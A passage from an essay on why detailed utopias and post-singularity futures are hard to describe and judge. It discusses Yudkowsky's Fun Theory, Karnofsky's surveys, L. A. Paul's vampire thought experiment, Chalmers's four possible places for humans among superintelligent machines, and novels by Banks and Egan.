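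Yudkowsky took up the same problem in a series of posts on *Fun Theory*, his name for the study of how to make a future worth living in. He wrote most of them in December 2008 and January 2009. In *Serious Stories*, he argued that the best story and the best life satisfy different criteria. Readers want characters who suffer, and find it excruciating when everything goes right for them. But few people feel that their own lives are emptier because they haven't been in mortal danger lately. He also suggested that writers find misery easier to convey than happiness because pain can be much more intense than pleasure.

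He answered Orwell with the example of people born unable to feel pain. If happiness needed contrast with pain, these people should have trouble being happy. They have to check themselves for cuts and burns, but he had never heard of them finding a shortage of pleasure unbearable. The example is suggestive, but such people can still be lonely, bored or bereaved, so they have other kinds of suffering to contrast with their happier moments.

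Yudkowsky (2009), in *Eutopia is Scary*, gave another explanation. Benjamin Franklin would probably agree that life has improved since the eighteenth century, but much of today's world would disgust or frighten him. Yudkowsky argued that a really good future should shock us in the same way, whereas utopian authors try to make theirs comforting and safe. As an experiment, he invented a world meant to offend him, in which people consider it rude to discuss science in public because it spoils the pleasure of discovery, but he found it attractive. He warned readers not to assume that a shocking change is a good one, because most would be for the worse.

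*31 Laws of Fun* (2009) condenses the series into advice for authors. Yudkowsky told them to imagine an ordinary day after people have got used to utopia, not the moment when they hear the good news. He wanted challenges to replace drudgery, and each person's life to keep improving. He also thought that people should not have to compete with vastly superior minds. Many futures fail these criteria for a good future, including Bostrom's solved world if its inhabitants have nothing to strive for, but that doesn't make them less likely.

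Yudkowsky defended some vagueness. MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] Seduced by Imagination*, reprints a summary of his view that people lack reliable specific information about the future, and that very detailed pleasant scenarios can make their actual lives seem dull. Vagueness makes sense for someone who only wants to stay hopeful, but as Bostrom pointed out in 1998, people who want to steer the future need to know something about it.

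### Dull, homogeneous and alien

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, tried to measure how much people like utopias by showing descriptions of them to several hundred people. He reports in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* (2021) that none averaged as much as 4 on a five-point scale. The most popular was a rich society in which people could do whatever they wanted as long as they left others alone. In the sequel, *Visualizing Utopia*, he adds that individual features did much better. "No one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and the absence of racial and sexual discrimination all scored at least 4.5. Orwell had noticed the same pattern in Wells, that people liked the parts of a utopia but disliked the whole.

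Karnofsky thinks detailed utopias tend to sound dull because they have no conflict, homogeneous because an author can describe only a few ways of life, and alien because they lack the many small things readers value about their own lives but can't list. His example is B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two*, in which people work about four hours a day and spend the rest of their time on art, sport and study. Nearly every sentence in a summary of the novel sounded to him like an improvement, yet he pictured people forcing smiles and being afraid to complain.

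A writer can avoid this by being abstract. The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a framework in which people move freely between communities they choose. Karnofsky saw that such a utopia offends few people but is hard to picture. It rules out little about daily life, so readers can imagine whatever they like. Advocates who want to win people over therefore have a reason to stay vague even if they have definite ideas about daily life.

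Karnofsky tried to get around the problem by offering a range of worlds. The most cautious is today's world without cancer, which is clear and which almost anyone would welcome, but it inspires nobody. At the other extreme, everyone feels the greatest possible pleasure all the time, which many readers would call a dystopia. He also imagined a waiting room with doors to four different worlds. People could try one for decades and then come back, and could decide beforehand whether to remember that they had a choice. He found this more satisfying than any of the four worlds by itself. Yudkowsky would probably have objected, since one of his laws for authors is that adding choices can make life worse. People feel the loss of the options they give up, and a challenge feels less real when they can always leave it.

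### Are the futures bad, or only the descriptions?

Karnofsky thought that utopias have a poor reputation more because imagination is limited than because of anything wrong with utopia. His best argument is that a description of today's world might have sounded horrible to most people a thousand years ago, although most people's lives have probably improved since then. If so, a bad first impression of a described future is a poor guide to whether life in it would be good.

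Suppose a reader thinks that 90% of good futures and 95% of bad ones would sound unpleasant in a one-page description. If she gives a particular future a 50% chance of being good, then reads a page about it and dislikes it, she should lower that probability only to about 49%, since 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.475) ≈ 0.49. Her dislike would be much stronger evidence that the future is bad if good futures usually sounded good.

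The difference between Karnofsky's scores for features and for whole worlds also fits his explanation, but doesn't prove it. People may rightly like each feature and dislike the combination, just as they might like garlic and chocolate but not together. His respondents were also rating a paragraph, which isn't the same as rating a place after living there for ten years.

Hanson, quoted in Cold Takes' *Utopia Links*, offers a less flattering explanation. He thinks that people praise peace and comfort because doing so makes them look good, but that their allegiance to such a world is "paper thin" and they crave a fight in which they might rise above others. If he is right, the reader's boredom is a real warning, because the inhabitants would be bored too.

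Surveys of existing countries give Hanson little support. People in Finland and Denmark, which are rich and peaceful, rate their lives much higher than people in poor and violent countries, and they don't seem to miss hunger or war. But Danes still have careers, rivals and elections, so their answers don't show how people would feel after deep redundancy. The evidence supports Karnofsky on moderate improvements but leaves the question open for a world as different as Bostrom's.

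In an interview on Clearer Thinking, Bostrom suggested that such a future can seem like somebody else's life. People's projects depend on their present circumstances, so when they imagine a world where none of those projects apply, they may feel that they are losing themselves. This is different from thinking that the world would be bad for whoever lived in it.

### Becoming a vampire

The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that a person can't judge the value of some lives until she has lived them. Her best-known example is an offer to become a vampire, painlessly but permanently. Your friends have accepted, and they say that being a vampire is wonderful, but that you can't understand what it is like while you are human.

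Suppose you want to choose by comparing what the two lives would be like for you. You know roughly what human life is like, but according to Paul no amount of thinking will tell you what it is like to be a vampire, so you can't put a value on that life. The change would also alter what you want. Your friends used to hate the idea of drinking blood and now love it, and it isn't obvious whether you should choose by your current tastes or the ones you would acquire. Paul concluded that you can't choose rationally in this way, but that you could still choose rationally based on whether you want to discover what the new life is like.

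Other philosophers replied that ignorance of what an experience is like needn't prevent a sensible choice. Elizabeth Harman argued that people can learn from testimony how good or bad such an experience is likely to be. Richard Pettigrew proposed treating its value like any other unknown. If people like you give it a value of +10 in seven cases out of ten and −20 in the other three, and staying human is worth 0, the expected value of the bite is

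0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1,

so you should just about accept. Paul's answer is that someone who decides like this has let statistics about other people replace her own view of her life. That may be uncomfortable, but patients do much the same when they choose between operations, and few of us think them irrational.

This reply works less well for life after a singularity, because nobody has experienced it. Even if we could ask the inhabitants of a plastic utopia, people who can set their own moods might say they were delighted whether or not their lives were any good, as the characters in *Brave New World* do. We would have to rely on general knowledge, such as that people suffer when they are lonely or in pain. That knowledge applies well only to inhabitants with minds like ours, not to those who have redesigned themselves.

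But Paul's argument doesn't show that we can't know the facts about such a world. You could know before the bite that vampires live for centuries, sleep during the day and drink blood. You could predict the price of blood if half the city became vampires. You would be missing only what it is like to live that way. Bostrom made a similar distinction in 1998, when he said that we might have abstract knowledge of posthumans without any intuitive grasp of their lives. A critic can fairly ask advocates how long people will live and who will make the decisions. If she also insists on knowing how that life would feel, she may be asking for something that no description could give her.

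### Four places for people

Some useful descriptions leave out feelings and daily routines. In his 2010 paper on the singularity, Chalmers named four ways human beings might fit into a world of much more intelligent machines. They are extinction; isolation, in which people live apart from the machines and have little to do with them; inferiority, in which people live among the machines as lesser beings; and integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves, for example by moving their minds gradually onto computers. He thought that isolation would cut people off from progress and that inferiority threatened to make their lives much less significant, so he took integration most seriously as a goal.

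Chalmers was setting out options, not predicting which would happen, but his list does exclude a future in which people stay as they are, live alongside superhuman machines and remain their equals. A reader who had given that future a 30% probability, and then accepted the list as complete, would learn about half a bit, since log₂(1/0.7) ≈ 0.51. That is much less than the 2.3 bits in the earlier example of Good's prediction. How much else the list excludes depends on what inferiority means. If it means only having less ability, it covers both people who give orders to an obedient superintelligence and people with no power at all.

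Knowing which of the four places people end up in would tell us much more. The clairvoyant could recognise extinction immediately and usually tell isolation from integration, but she would need rules for classifying someone with a small implant and a world in which some people integrate and others move to a remote island. Bostrom's utopians could be in either of two places. If they don't enhance their minds, they are inferior to the machines that look after them, and if they use their technology to become superintelligent, they have integrated.

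### What a novel can show

Novelists have gone much further than philosophers in describing such places from the inside. Iain M. Banks set most of his science fiction, beginning with *Consider Phlebas* (1987), in or around the Culture, a society without money in which enormously intelligent machines called Minds run nearly everything. In *The Player of Games* (1988), a man who has mastered almost every game grows bored with his comfortable life, and the Culture sends him to compete in a cruel empire whose citizens choose their ruler through a game.

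As Karnofsky points out, most of the action in these books comes from the Culture's dealings with hostile civilizations. This makes the books poor evidence that a utopia can be interesting without enemies. But Crooked Timber's *The Circumstances of an Accident* observes that people in the Culture still have feuds, jealousy and bad sex, though their political system doesn't cause them. Utopian writers are usually trying to solve political problems, so a utopia needn't make everyone happy or remove every source of conflict. Yudkowsky complained instead that the Minds overshadow the human characters, which he thought people would dislike in life as well as in fiction.

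Greg Egan's *Diaspora* (1997) is about much stranger beings. It opens in the thirtieth century, when most people are software living in communities called polises. Others are robots, and others still have bodies of flesh, some so altered that neighbouring groups can barely understand each other. People called bridgers change themselves in small steps so that somebody can always translate. The first chapter describes how a polis creates a new mind with no parents, and how that mind comes to see itself as a person. Campbell had told Vinge that nobody could write about a human with amplified intelligence. Egan's citizens still argue, make friends and get bored in ways that readers recognise, so *Diaspora* doesn't prove Campbell wrong about minds far beyond ours. But it shows that a writer can make an unfamiliar society of software people coherent enough for readers to follow.

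A coherent story is good evidence against the claim that no such world is possible or describable, but it is not conclusive, because a novelist can leave out whatever doesn't work. If a society without money had no fair way to decide who got the only house on a headland, the novelist could avoid mentioning the house. Egan can leave out less than most writers because he works out parts of his imaginary physics in detail and readers can check his mathematics.

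The coherence of an imagined future is almost no evidence that it is probable. A chess problem can be legal and elegant even if no two players will ever reach its position. Novelists also choose events that make a good story, and each detail they add makes the whole less likely, as it does in Hanson's nonfiction book *The Age of Em*. Hanson at least gave reasons for expecting low wages if copying minds is cheap. Egan only needed to make his polises consistent, so evidence about whether anyone will ever build one has to come from outside the novel.
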